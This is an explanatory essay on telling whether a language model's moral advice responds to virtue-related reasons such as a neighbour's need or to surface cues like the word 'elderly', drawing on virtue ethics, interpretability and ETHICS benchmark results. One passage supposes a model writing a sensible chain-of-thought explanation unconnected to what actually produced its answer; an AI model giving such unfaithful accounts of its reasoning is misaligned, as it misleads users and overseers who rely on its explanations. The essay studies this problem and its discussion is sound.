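# Internal states and virtue-related reasons: how to show what a learned ethical system is responding to

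## What the question is and the terms it needs

A learned ethical system is a model that produces moral judgments, advice or conduct from patterns it picked up in training rather than from hand-written rules. A familiar example is a chatbot that answers questions about how to treat other people. Such a system can reach a sound verdict because something in it tracks what matters in the case, or because certain words usually go with certain verdicts in its training data. The verdict looks the same either way, but interpretability, the study of what a model computes between its input and output, offers tools that might distinguish the two.

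Suppose someone tells a language model that an elderly neighbour can't get her shopping up the stairs, and asks whether to help. The model advises them to carry the bags. That is good advice, but what in the message produced it?

When a model recommends helping an elderly neighbour, it may be responding to the neighbour's inability to manage. A generous person would respond to that, which makes it a virtue-related reason, meaning a consideration that a given virtue, here generosity, makes its possessor responsive to. Or the model may recommend anything that sounds favourable, as helping a neighbour does. Or it may be responding to the words "elderly" and "help", because in the training text they mostly appeared together where someone approved of something.

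The message contains a need, a pleasant tone and both words, so a model driven by any one of these would advise carrying the bags. Ten more messages of the same sort would do little to show which one the model responds to, because people tend to describe those in need in warm language and with the word "help", so all three appear together in ordinary text.

### Machines that learn ethics from examples

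The question applies to small neural networks trained on moral cases, virtuous machines that philosophers have proposed and occasionally built, classifiers that label a sentence "acceptable" or "wrong", and today's language models. The designers of virtuous machines encountered the problem early.

Most early work on moral machines used duties or utilities. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, attributes this to how easily a duty translates into an if-then statement and a utility into a quantity for the program to maximise. He cites a survey of more than 50 implementations, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics. An instruction like "be generous" is hard to program because what generosity requires depends on the case. Critics of virtue ethics call it uncodifiable for this reason, and some have concluded that no machine could compute it.

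Neural networks made the lack of a stated rule look like an advantage. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure gradually adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Aristotle held that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people come to know through experience, and that this is why the young lack it. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) reads this as close to a description of machine learning, since a trained model's performance also improves with experience. It proposes that machines learn virtue partly by trial and reward and partly by imitating people of good character. It also argues that the hard part of most moral situations is noticing them. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, for example, deciding to offer her a seat is easy once a passenger has seen that she needs one, but the passenger (or the machine) has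 to be paying attention.

Actual systems were more modest. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, recounts how Guarini, from 2006 on, built networks that learned to sort cases into permissible and impermissible without any explicit principle. Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, built on this idea by proposing an agent that finds moral patterns in data about human behaviour. They wanted to breed populations of networks and select the ones that solved moral problems best, treating virtues as the dispositions that emerged. Stenseke objects that the search has no practical limit, that the standard for selecting a network is unclear, and that the reported results are fragments of an experiment in which networks spotted anomalies in moral data. He also finds Berberich and Diepold's work short on technical detail.

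Stenseke's own agents act in a simulated world where they must balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. Small networks represent the virtues, and they change according to whether an action brought the agent closer to its built-in ends. Stenseke reports that the agents learned to handle the cooperation problems. However, they face a handful of situations that their designer defined, while a language model has to respond to whatever people type.

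Language models have brought the vocabulary of virtue back into use on a much larger scale. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a set of experiments on models trained to follow different written constitutions, quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which aims for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) ask people and models to rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas, then compare the rankings with reference orderings that at least 95% of their respondents had confirmed. This gives each model a profile of practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. The profile shows which responses a model prefers but not what the model was responding to when it preferred them, so a model could score high on justice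 and still be quite sensitive to wording.

Berberich and Diepold concede near the end of their paper that virtue ethics "has a hard time giving reasons for its actions". Someone who acts from duty can point to the duty, and a consequentialist can point to the outcome, but a virtue-based machine would have to show how experience formed the virtues behind its action. They expected this to be even harder for a neural network, because they thought it almost impossible to extract intuitive reasons from so many weights. They admit that the similarity between virtue ethics and machine learning is a disadvantage here. They add that an agent that cannot give reasons cannot take responsibility, and that victims of a machine's mistake have a right to an explanation.

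That was a fair assessment in 2018, but it concerns the weights, which are the same for every input. Much of the later work looks at the numbers a network computes from those weights while it processes a particular text. The shopping message and a message about tax returns produce different numbers, which researchers can compare.

### How a language model gets from text to an output

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers that usually has thousands of entries in current models.

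These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at one position gives every position up to that point a score for relevance, takes an average of their contents weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the vector where it is working. At the word "her", for instance, a head might bring in information from "neighbour". After that, a small network processes each position on its own and adds its result as well. The vector that a model holds at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer changes it like this:

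new hidden state = old hidden state + what the attention heads bring in + what the small network adds

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. So if the answer to the shopping question begins with "Yes", that word came from the hidden state at the end of the question. Any information about the neighbour that influenced it had to reach that position through attention heads.

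A direction is a vector in the same space as the hidden states which researchers take to stand for one property of the input. To see how strongly a hidden state h points along a direction v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Suppose v has only two entries, (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state of (2, 1) then scores 2.0, and a hidden state of (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. If texts about people who cannot manage score high on v and texts about people who can manage score low, a researcher may guess that v stands for need. But if cheerful texts with nobody in need also score high, v probably stands for something closer to favourable tone than to need.

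### Three kinds of reason

Asking what a model responds to sounds like asking for its reason, and philosophers use "reason" in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses two examples to distinguish these senses.

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. For example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce one. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, although the reduction in obesity is still a normative reason for the tax.

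Some reasons only explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing but doesn't justify it. It also isn't the consideration he acts on, since he is thinking about what he thinks Desdemona has done and hardly about his own beliefs.

In the shopping case, the neighbour's inability to manage is a normative reason to carry her bags. If that consideration produced the advice, it is the nearest thing the model has to a motivating reason. If the words "elderly" and "help" produced the advice, they only explain it, because the presence of those words in a sentence is not a reason to carry anyone's bags.

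Whether a language model can have motivating reasons in the full sense is disputable. Most accounts require that an agent at least believe the consideration it acts on, and some require knowledge. Comparing the explanations of the shopping advice requires only a weaker sense, in which some state inside the model represents the neighbour's need and helped to produce the output. That state would not itself be the reason, just as Othello's belief is not the thing he acts on. Some philosophers once identified motivating reasons with mental states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a minority view now.

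A person can be aware of a reason without acting on it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone may see two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. Similarly, a model's hidden states might contain information about a neighbour's need while its output depends only on the word "elderly".

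### Why the answer matters in practice

Few people would care which of the three imagined models they were using if the models always agreed, but it is easy to find messages on which they disagree. One message might describe a man of 24 with his wrist in plaster, standing at the foot of the stairs with four bags. He needs help, though the message contains neither "elderly" nor "help". A message saying that an elderly man wants help to empty his sister's bank account contains both words but gives no reason to be generous. In a third case, a neighbour carries her own shopping every morning for the exercise and is proud of it. A model driven by tone may still recommend surprising her by taking the bags, because the gesture sounds kind.

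People who have only seen the model give good advice about elderly neighbours therefore need to know what caused that advice before they rely on the model for anything else. Developers need to know this to repair the model. If it was responding to two words, they might rebalance the training text so that those words appear with disapproval as often as with approval. That repair would not fix the fault if the model was responding to tone.

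In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) build a proposal on concerns of this kind. They discuss the Moral Turing Test, under which two systems with the same inputs and outputs have the same moral status. Berberich and Diepold had accepted a similar standard, calling a machine moral if its conduct passed for a human's. Vijayaraghavan and Badea answer that a machine could pass by memorising enough varied examples. They are willing to count memorising as a type of morality, but object that it gives no guarantee about cases outside the training set.

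They set out four levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to build. The first is a black box, whose workings nobody can inspect. The second is a black box with explanations that another model supplies afterwards. The third is algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns. The fourth is decomposability, an intuitive step-by-step explanation of each major decision. The level a system needs depends on what it is for and how many people it affects.

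| Kind of agent | Minimum that Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose |
|---|---|
| Black box that people are to trust | Explanations or sequences of decisions that stay consistent across important groups in the data |
| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus explanations during processing or decomposability for the task in hand |
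| Many agents acting together | Rules or probabilistic limits for each agent, combined into limits for the group |

A language model that gives advice about neighbours is a general-purpose agent, so it falls under the demanding third row. The proposal also advises against agents that learn their morality entirely from their environment, since they are more likely to pick up bad principles and carry them into new settings. Language models initially learn in much this way, although developers then train many of them towards written principles.

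Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe their minimums as general safety rules based on limited evidence. When they wrote, attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks had succeeded mostly on toy models far smaller than any in use. For large language models, they looked to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out steps of reasoning before its answer. This would meet the demand for an explanation only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. A model could base its answer on the word "elderly" and still write a sensible explanation about a neighbour who cannot manage the stairs.

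## What a virtue-related reason is

Advice to carry the neighbour's bags can be correct without having anything to do with generosity, much as a person can write a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar. Aristotle points out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone may get a sentence right by luck or because another person suggested it. He calls them a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar.

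### Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. This raises a puzzle, because anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He solved it by separating the act from the way a person does it. An act counts as just if a just person would do it. The person who does it counts as just only if he also acts with knowledge, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

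Aristotle thinks only knowledge matters in a craft, because the product just has to be good. For virtue, he thinks knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions count for everything. A user who wants advice about the shopping may treat a model's answer as a craft product and ask only whether it is good. Asking what the model was responding to holds it to a standard closer to the one for virtue.

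Firmness of character concerns many acts over time, and whether a machine could have it is a separate question. For a single piece of advice, the relevant condition is choosing the act for its own sake. This rules out someone who carries the bags to impress onlookers. But it doesn't specify what a generous person is thinking as she carries them, which might be that this is the generous thing to do or simply that the bags are too heavy for her neighbour.

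Modern virtue ethicists typically set similar conditions, which Barry (2016) lists in *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*. The agent has to intend the good result, act for the right reason with no ulterior motive, do so fairly predictably, and have the appropriate feeling. Someone who helps grudgingly or on a whim doesn't meet these conditions.

### The reasons that belong to each virtue

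Rosalind Hursthouse gave an influential account of acting for the right reasons in her book *On Virtue Ethics*. Copp and Sobel (2004) explain in *Morality and Virtue* that, for her, a virtue disposes a person to act in certain ways, for characteristic reasons and in a characteristic manner, to have certain attitudes and emotions, and to notice quickly when the virtue is at issue. An honest person, for example, tells the truth for the right reasons, deplores dishonesty, and sees when a situation calls for honesty.

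Copp and Sobel contrast Hursthouse's account with Thomas Hurka's theory, on which virtues are attitudes such as loving what is good and hating what is evil. An attitude can last only a moment, whereas a virtue on Hursthouse's account shapes a person's practical reasoning, including what she treats as a reason.

Barry gives examples of such reasons, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams. A generous person acts on considerations like "they need our help" and "he will really like this". A fair person acts on the fact that someone arrived first, or that nobody has yet heard the other side of the story. An honest person may say something just because it is true. Hardly any of these considerations refer to a virtue.

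The definition of a virtue-related reason can now be more exact:

A consideration C is a virtue-related reason for a virtue V if part of having V is being disposed to notice C, to count it in favour of an action, and to act because of it.

The neighbour's age is at most a rough sign that the bags may be too heavy for her, so it doesn't fit this definition for generosity. A generous person who learned that she was stronger than most people of 30 would stop treating her age as a reason to help.

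The same situation can supply reasons for several virtues. Annas (2022), in *Virtuous People and Moral Reasons*, imagines a passenger who stands up for a child whom others are bullying on a bus. The passenger sees that the child is suffering and can't get out of it alone, which calls for compassion. She also sees an injustice and a risk that she ought to take.

A virtue-related reason may also fail to decide the case. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) considers a situation in which an action will upset one person, but the important fact is that another person has a right to it. A kind person notices the hurt feelings and still sees that the right matters more. In the earlier example, an elderly man wants help emptying his sister's bank account. A generous person notices that he wants help, but his sister's claim to her own money settles what to do.

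This definition starts from a trait and works out which considerations belong to it. Some philosophers go in the other direction. Hurka's *Virtuous acts, virtuous dispositions* describes how W. D. Ross first identified virtuous motives and then defined the virtues as dispositions to have and act on them. The three motives Ross recognised were the desires to do one's duty, to bring about something good, and to give another being pleasure or spare it pain. On his approach, a single act can be generous whatever the agent is usually like. This suits the study of a single output, because a researcher can ask what produced a piece of advice before knowing how the model generally behaves.

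### Acting on a need and acting on the thought "this is generous"

Williams argued that a generous person usually acts because someone needs help, and seldom because helping would be generous. In philosophers' terms, someone acts as a virtuous person would *de re* ("about the thing") when they act on the considerations that move a virtuous person, whatever they call those considerations. They do so *de dicto* ("about what is said") when they act on the thought that a virtuous person would do this. The same distinction applies to right action, where someone may respond to what makes an act right, such as a person's need, or to the fact that it is right.

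A case from Simon Keller, which Barry discusses at length, separates the two. Arthur, Benjamin and Christine are spending the night in a hut while a family outside struggles to put up a tent in cold, wet and windy weather. All three decide to invite the family in. Arthur does it because the family needs help, Benjamin because a generous person would, and Christine because a fully virtuous person would. Arthur seems the most generous, although he is the only one who isn't thinking about virtue.

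Keller thinks this is awkward for virtue ethics. Hursthouse defines a right action as what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. If inviting the hikers in is right because a virtuous agent would do it, then Christine is responding to what makes the action right and Arthur isn't, even though Arthur acts better. Barry replies that the definition should be read *de re*. On that reading, the hikers' need makes the invitation right, and that need also moves Arthur. Keller objects that if needs and rights fully justify the action, it is unclear what is left for virtue to explain. Barry answers that an action's origins still matter because the agent has to respond to the need in the right way.

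Benjamin isn't indifferent to the hikers either. As Barry points out, being generous involves caring about other people's needs, so someone who sincerely wants to be generous already thinks those needs are important. Arthur might say afterwards that it would have been unkind to leave the family outside, but this wouldn't show that he had been thinking about kindness when he opened the door.

### Who deserves credit for doing the right thing

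The distinction matters to a debate about moral worth, the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing beyond the fact that it was right. Barry quotes one of the best-known cases, Michael Stocker's hospital visitor. You are bored and recovering from a long illness when Smith comes all the way across town to see you. When you thank him warmly, he explains that he is only doing his duty, or perhaps that he knows of nobody who needs cheering up more, and you realize that he didn't really come because of you.

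In the last of Smith's possible explanations, he came because you needed cheering up more than anyone else he knew, so he was responding to a need, just as Arthur was. That may be enough for kindness, but you thought he had come as a friend, and a friend would have come for you in particular. So a state that tracks need may be the right thing to look for when studying generosity but not friendship. In *Moral virtues and responsiveness for reasons*, Cullity makes a related distinction between aim and motive. Two visitors can both aim to cheer up a patient, but one can act more virtuously because of why he has that aim.

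Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His customers get what they are owed, but that isn't why he charges them fairly. Kant thought that an act has moral worth only when the agent does it from duty, so even helping others out of natural sympathy lacks moral worth.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this wrongs Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he feels that he has done wrong. In *Unprincipled Virtue*, Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit. Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he would never put it that way. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person, so Huck acts for the right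 reason even though he believes he is doing wrong.

Julia Markovits defends the principle that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. She applies this to a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored him if his dog had been there too. The man plainly isn't virtuous, but Markovits still gives him credit for the rescue if the stranger's danger moved him. Arpaly also considers how deeply the agent cares, so she could give him less credit.

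Other philosophers think this gives too much credit for luck. Suppose someone carries the neighbour's bags because the neighbour needs help, but would have done the same if it had meant leaving a toddler alone beside a busy road. The neighbour's need made the act right on this occasion, but the helper wasn't keeping track of whether it was right. Paulina Sliwa therefore argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and does it out of a concern to do what is right. Zoë Johnson King similarly argues that a person can respond to the feature that makes an act right and still do the right thing by accident. On views like these, Huck may have a good heart, but he doesn't deserve the credit due to someone who does the right thing on purpose.

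The two sides disagree about whether moral worth requires a connection between the need and a judgment that the act is right. The person who would have left the toddler is a strong example for Sliwa, but a defender of Arpaly can answer that this person also fails to respond to the toddler's need, so the fault may be noticing too few of the things that matter. Huck is a strong example for Arpaly because his judgment about what is right is corrupt. If he had cared more about doing what he thought was right, he would have handed Jim over.

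Annas rejects the idea that virtuous people rarely think in terms of virtue. In one of her examples, a woman takes on extra work for a sick colleague because generosity requires it. Annas adds that virtuous people also think about what is right. She calls "right" and "ought" thin terms because, on their own, they give almost no guidance about what to do. Children begin by doing what their parents call right, and gradually learn why a brave or generous person would act that way. An adult who helps because it is the right thing to do can then draw on what she understands about bravery and compassion.

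This view is closer to Williams's than it first seems. He allowed that a virtuous person sometimes acts on thoughts like "that would be rude", and denied only that such thoughts are more fundamental than the others. The passenger in Annas's example has to see that the child is suffering before she can see that compassion requires anything of her. So on Annas's view a virtuous person may use the concept of compassion, but she can't use it well unless she is sensitive to suffering.

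Annas also gives an example in which a virtue affects which options a person notices. A father runs a business honestly for many years, and then his son, who cares only about money, takes it over. The son soon finds ways to cheat clients that had never occurred to his father. The father's honesty had kept such schemes from coming to mind, so he didn't weigh honesty against profit each time. A researcher who looked only for a thought about honesty at the moment of decision could miss a virtue that works like this.

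### Virtue as a sensitivity

McDowell thinks a person can be kind without having the concept of kindness. A kind person may think of what she does only as "the thing to do", and think of her fair and honest actions in the same way. A more articulate observer can sort her actions under the names of different virtues. McDowell goes on to argue that the virtue itself is a kind of perception:

1. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it.
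2. She doesn't do this from blind instinct, like a lioness defending her cubs. She acts because the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time.
3. Someone who is reliably aware of such requirements knows something, and we can call this ability a sensitivity.
4. The requirement is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation, she wouldn't be showing kindness.
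5. Her sensitivity therefore fully explains her kind actions.
6. A virtue is the state that explains the actions that manifest it, so the virtue of kindness is this sensitivity.

The claim that the sensitivity fully explains the actions is the step most open to challenge, because it seems that another person could see exactly what the kind person sees and do nothing. In that case, the kind person must have something extra, such as a desire to help. McDowell, following Aristotle, answers that the other person doesn't quite see the same thing, because a contrary desire clouds his view. To a courageous person facing danger for a good cause, the danger is no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that is outweighed. McDowell says that the reason for standing firm has "silenced" it. Someone who is still tempted to run away sees the situation differently, even if he stays.

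McDowell acknowledges that this argument relies on a special conception of virtue, and that in ordinary cases people do see a reason clearly and fail to act on it. A reader who doesn't share that conception can keep the desire separate. The argument still usefully distinguishes knowing about a need from seeing it as what matters most. In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. Someone else who was invited might know just as well that the friend is in trouble but think mainly about the party.

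### Why no rule captures it

If virtue is knowledge, it is natural to ask for a statement of what the virtuous person knows. McDowell argues that nobody can give one:

1. If a rule captured what a virtuous person knows, someone could work out her judgments by applying the rule mechanically to the facts of each case.
2. However carefully she wrote down her rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind.
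3. A person can judge consistently without following a rule that anyone could state.
4. There is therefore no good reason to suppose that such a rule must lie behind her judgments.

McDowell does not prove the claim about exceptions. He thinks it should be obvious to anyone not prejudiced in favour of rules, and he cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Because of this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle might count as a forefather of particularism, a family of views that give moral principles little or no role in moral judgment.

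The claim about consistency draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you tell someone to keep adding 2. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His answers up to 1,000 fit both your rule and the one he seems to be following. McDowell thinks our confidence that others will continue as we expect rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what. He thinks we gain no further confidence by imagining, as people tend to, that the rule sets in motion a mental mechanism that keeps them on track. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then depending on it is not a flaw in moral judgment.

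Both parts of the argument apply to language models. A model could give good advice about a thousand neighbours and very bad advice about the next one. McDowell would only partly agree that looking inside the model solves this problem. He accepts that a scientific argument about a physiological mechanism can support predictions of what someone will do, and evidence about hidden states could do the same for a model. But he denies that predicting behaviour is enough to show that someone understands what he is doing. For example, a person might continue a number series correctly after 1,000 while feeling that mere habit had taken over from his reason.

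### Do generous acts have anything in common?

McDowell argued that nobody can state a rule for virtue. In a later paper, he raised the possibility that the things a moral term applies to have nothing in common except what the term itself picks out. Philosophers call this shapelessness. A generous person might give money, give up an opportunity to someone who would benefit more from it, or stay away because her help would be a nuisance. These acts don't have much in common when described without moral vocabulary.

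In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen states the thesis as the claim that no real similarity we can understand in non-evaluative terms unites all the actual and possible things an evaluative term correctly applies to. This is stronger than the claim that no such similarity is part of the term's meaning. If someone discovered that all good things are pleasant, the thesis would be false for "good", even if "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".

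The lack of a rule that anyone can state also isn't enough to make generous acts shapeless, because, as Väyrynen notes, they might still share a pattern too complicated to put into words. He finds no direct argument for the shapelessness thesis in the literature, and observes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

The main objection comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They note that descriptive information guides moral judgment. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. If we then learn that she had to break it to save a life, we change our minds, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment. They also note that people learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, broadly in agreement with one another. They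 argue that if the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, learners would have nothing to pick up, and we couldn't explain their success with new cases.

McDowell had already considered how people learn from so few examples. He agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks a hidden pattern makes it no less remarkable, because the learner would have to guess an entire formula from a handful of cases. He finds it more plausible that instruction refines a sense of similarity that people already share. This answers the demand for a formula, but it is less effective against the demand for a pattern. A shared sense of similarity still has to respond to something in the cases, and McDowell's opponents can ask what that is.

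Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that a predicate applies to things because of how they are, so there must be something about them that makes it apply. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that this argument doesn't refute shapelessness, but concludes only that the thesis remains a live option.

The learning argument is the strongest on either side, and it applies directly to a trained model. If a model correctly recognises generous acts outside its training data, it must have picked up some pattern in the text. But that pattern might be warm language rather than whatever people follow when they use the word "generous". To refute shapelessness, the pattern would have to cover every possible generous act, and no test set could show that it does.

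Väyrynen thinks that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't special to moral terms. The states that count as pain, for instance, may share nothing that can be described without psychological vocabulary. The same could be true of need. A man with his wrist in plaster and a new parent who hasn't slept both need help, but the descriptions of their situations may share few words. Whether someone needs help is also arguably partly a question of value, since it depends on what they can reasonably be left to do without. So a researcher looking for need inside a model shouldn't expect it to reduce to a list of physical facts.

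### What to look for inside a model

Looking for a state that represents the word or concept "generous" is therefore different from looking for one that tracks need. McDowell's kind person doesn't need the concept to have the sensitivity, and someone who knows exactly what "generous" means could still walk past a neighbour without noticing that she is struggling.

A text can also describe a reason to be generous without describing a generous act. For example, a message might say only that the neighbour is standing at the foot of the stairs with bags she can't lift. She already needs help, but nobody has done anything yet that could be called generous. A state that tracks need should respond to this message. If a researcher instead compares the model's states for descriptions of generous acts and selfish ones, the difference may show only how the model represents an observer's judgement that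 an act is generous.

The debates about virtue and moral worth suggest several other targets. The table uses the shopping example and the human cases above.

| Candidate target | Comparable human case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "generous" | Someone who reacts to the word without following its meaning | The state appears even for "a generous helping of soup" and disappears when a paraphrase removes the word |
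| The concept of generosity | Benjamin, who wants to act as a generous person would | The state appears for generous acts described in other words, but not for the soup |
| Someone's need | Arthur, who sees that the hikers are cold and wet | The state changes when the neighbour can manage her bags and little else in the message changes; it appears for very different needs; altering it changes the advice |
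| Need as what matters most | The person who misses a party to comfort a friend | The state is strong when the need should decide the case, and weaker when someone else's right should decide it, although the need is still there |
| The rightness of the act | Someone who helps because it is the right thing to do | The state follows the verdict across cases of generosity, fairness and honesty, including cases where the right act sounds unpleasant |

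For Arpaly and Markovits, the most important evidence would show that the neighbour's need produced the advice. Sliwa and Johnson King would also want evidence that the model has a state representing the rightness of helping, and that this state contributed to the advice. A model could have both a state that tracks need and a state that represents rightness without any connection between them. To test for a connection, a researcher could alter the first state and see whether the second changes.

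## What it means to respond to surface statistics instead

The model may advise carrying the neighbour's bags because she needs help. The main rival explanation is that it is responding to surface statistics, which are regularities in wording, format or source that correlate with a moral verdict in the data but don't justify it. Examples may include the word "elderly" and the style of a website whose users approve of nearly everything they describe.

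The definition can take the same form as the one for a virtue-related reason:

A model responds to a surface statistic S if S was correlated with a verdict in the training data, S now helps produce that verdict, and S does not count in favour of it.

Checking the last condition requires an ethical judgment that researchers can't get from the data. In a training set, "elderly" might predict the advice to help just as well as an inability to manage does, so researchers have to judge for themselves that only the inability is a reason to help.

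### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages about neighbours and their shopping, half describe a neighbour who needs help with her bags and half describe one who doesn't. The right advice is to carry the bags in the first case and to let her carry them herself in the second. The word "elderly" appears in 95% of the messages where the neighbour needs help and 5% of those where she doesn't.

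A researcher then writes a balanced test of the same size using minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test. One pair describes an elderly neighbour who can't manage the stairs and an elderly neighbour who can. A matching pair describes a neighbour of 24 who can't and a neighbour of 24 who can. The presence or absence of the word "elderly" now matches the presence or absence of need in only half the messages.

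| Message | Ordinary test | Balanced test | Right advice | Advice from a model that follows only the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, with "elderly" | 475 | 250 | Carry the bags | Carry the bags |
| Need, without "elderly" | 25 | 250 | Carry the bags | Leave her to it |
| No need, with "elderly" | 25 | 250 | Leave her to it | Carry the bags |
| No need, without "elderly" | 475 | 250 | Leave her to it | Leave her to it |

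The model that follows only the word is right whenever the word and the need are both present or both absent, so it gets 950 of 1,000 cases right on the ordinary test and 500 of 1,000 on the balanced test.

A second model responds only to need but misreads 5% of messages, whatever words they contain, so it scores 95% on both tests. The two models therefore have the same score on the ordinary test, although only the second responds to need. A larger test with the same correlation between wording and need wouldn't distinguish them, because both would still score 95% on 100,000 messages in the same proportions.

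Real models may also mix the two. Suppose a model responds correctly to need in a fraction q of messages, chosen at random, and to the word in the rest. If need and the word agree in a fraction p of the test, then:

expected score = q + (1 − q)p

When q is one half, the model scores 97.5% on the ordinary test, which is better than either pure model. It scores 75% on the balanced test.

The ordinary test does contain a little useful evidence, in the 50 messages where need and the word disagree. The word-only model gets all 50 wrong, and the need-only model gets about 47 right. An average over 1,000 messages hides this difference, so a researcher has to suspect the word and look at those messages separately. If need and the word agreed in every message, the test would contain no such evidence.

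Balancing also controls for only one cue at a time. If the messages about need contain "can't" more often than the other messages, a model that relies on that word will still do well on the balanced test. The word "morally" is another possible cue, and one experiment has separated its effect from that of moral content. Researchers have to think of each cue and then write separate pairs to test for it.

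### How the ETHICS benchmark dealt with shortcuts

Builders of moral tests have known about this problem for years. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that includes a section on virtue. For that section, paid online workers chose two character traits and wrote a short scenario to show each, keeping the wording of the two scenarios similar. In one scenario, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and holds the door with his foot. In the other, he presses the button that closes the door. Other workers added traits that the character doesn't show, so each scenario came with five candidates, such as "polite", "rude", "mad", "shy" and "fearful". The model has to classify each trait as fitting or not, and it gets credit only if it classifies all five correctly.

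If one trait in five fits, a model that always outputs "no" classifies 80% of the traits correctly but gets no credit under this scoring, because it never gets a whole scenario right. A model that outputs "yes" at random one time in five gets all five traits right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, about 8.2%, which is the chance score that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

The paired wording was meant to prevent shortcuts. "Elevator" and "running" appear in both of Eric's scenarios, so neither word indicates the answer. A phrase like "held the door" still might, if it usually appears near "polite" in ordinary text.

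Hendrycks and colleagues also filtered the examples. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidates and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They put the candidates that the small models did worst on into a separate Hard Test. The idea is that a shortcut makes an example easy, so removing easy examples removes shortcuts. The table gives some of their results as percentages. For comparison, it includes the part on commonsense morality, where the model says whether a narrator clearly did something wrong.

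| Model | Virtue: Test | Virtue: Hard Test | Commonsense: Test | Commonsense: Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.2 | 8.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging, which ignores word order | 8.5 | 8.1 | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| BERT-base | 33.1 | 8.6 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 64.1 | 37.8 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues further trained BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge, two language models of the time, on ETHICS examples. On the commonsense part, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 86.5% to about chance on the Hard Test, much as the word-only model's does on the balanced test. Word averaging fell below chance, which suggests that the vocabulary in the Hard Test tended to point towards the wrong verdict.

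We can't conclude from the filter that BERT-base was relying on shortcuts. One of the two small models was a compressed version of BERT, so BERT-base was likely to struggle with the same examples that model did badly on. The filter also removes easy examples whether they are easy because of a shortcut or because their moral point is obvious.

The virtue part also tests whether the model understands virtue concepts more than whether it responds to virtue-related reasons, since the model receives the word "polite" and only has to decide whether it fits.

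### What later work found

Scores on at least some parts of ETHICS rose quickly. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) reports a new prompting method that beat human accuracy on a subset of the benchmark. According to Imbue, whose team did the work, the model was GPT-3 and the examples came from the commonsense part. But Albrecht and colleagues also found that the model's errors differed systematically from people's, and that slight changes to existing examples could flip its output. So a model can be more accurate than people on average and still fail on rewordings that wouldn't trouble them.

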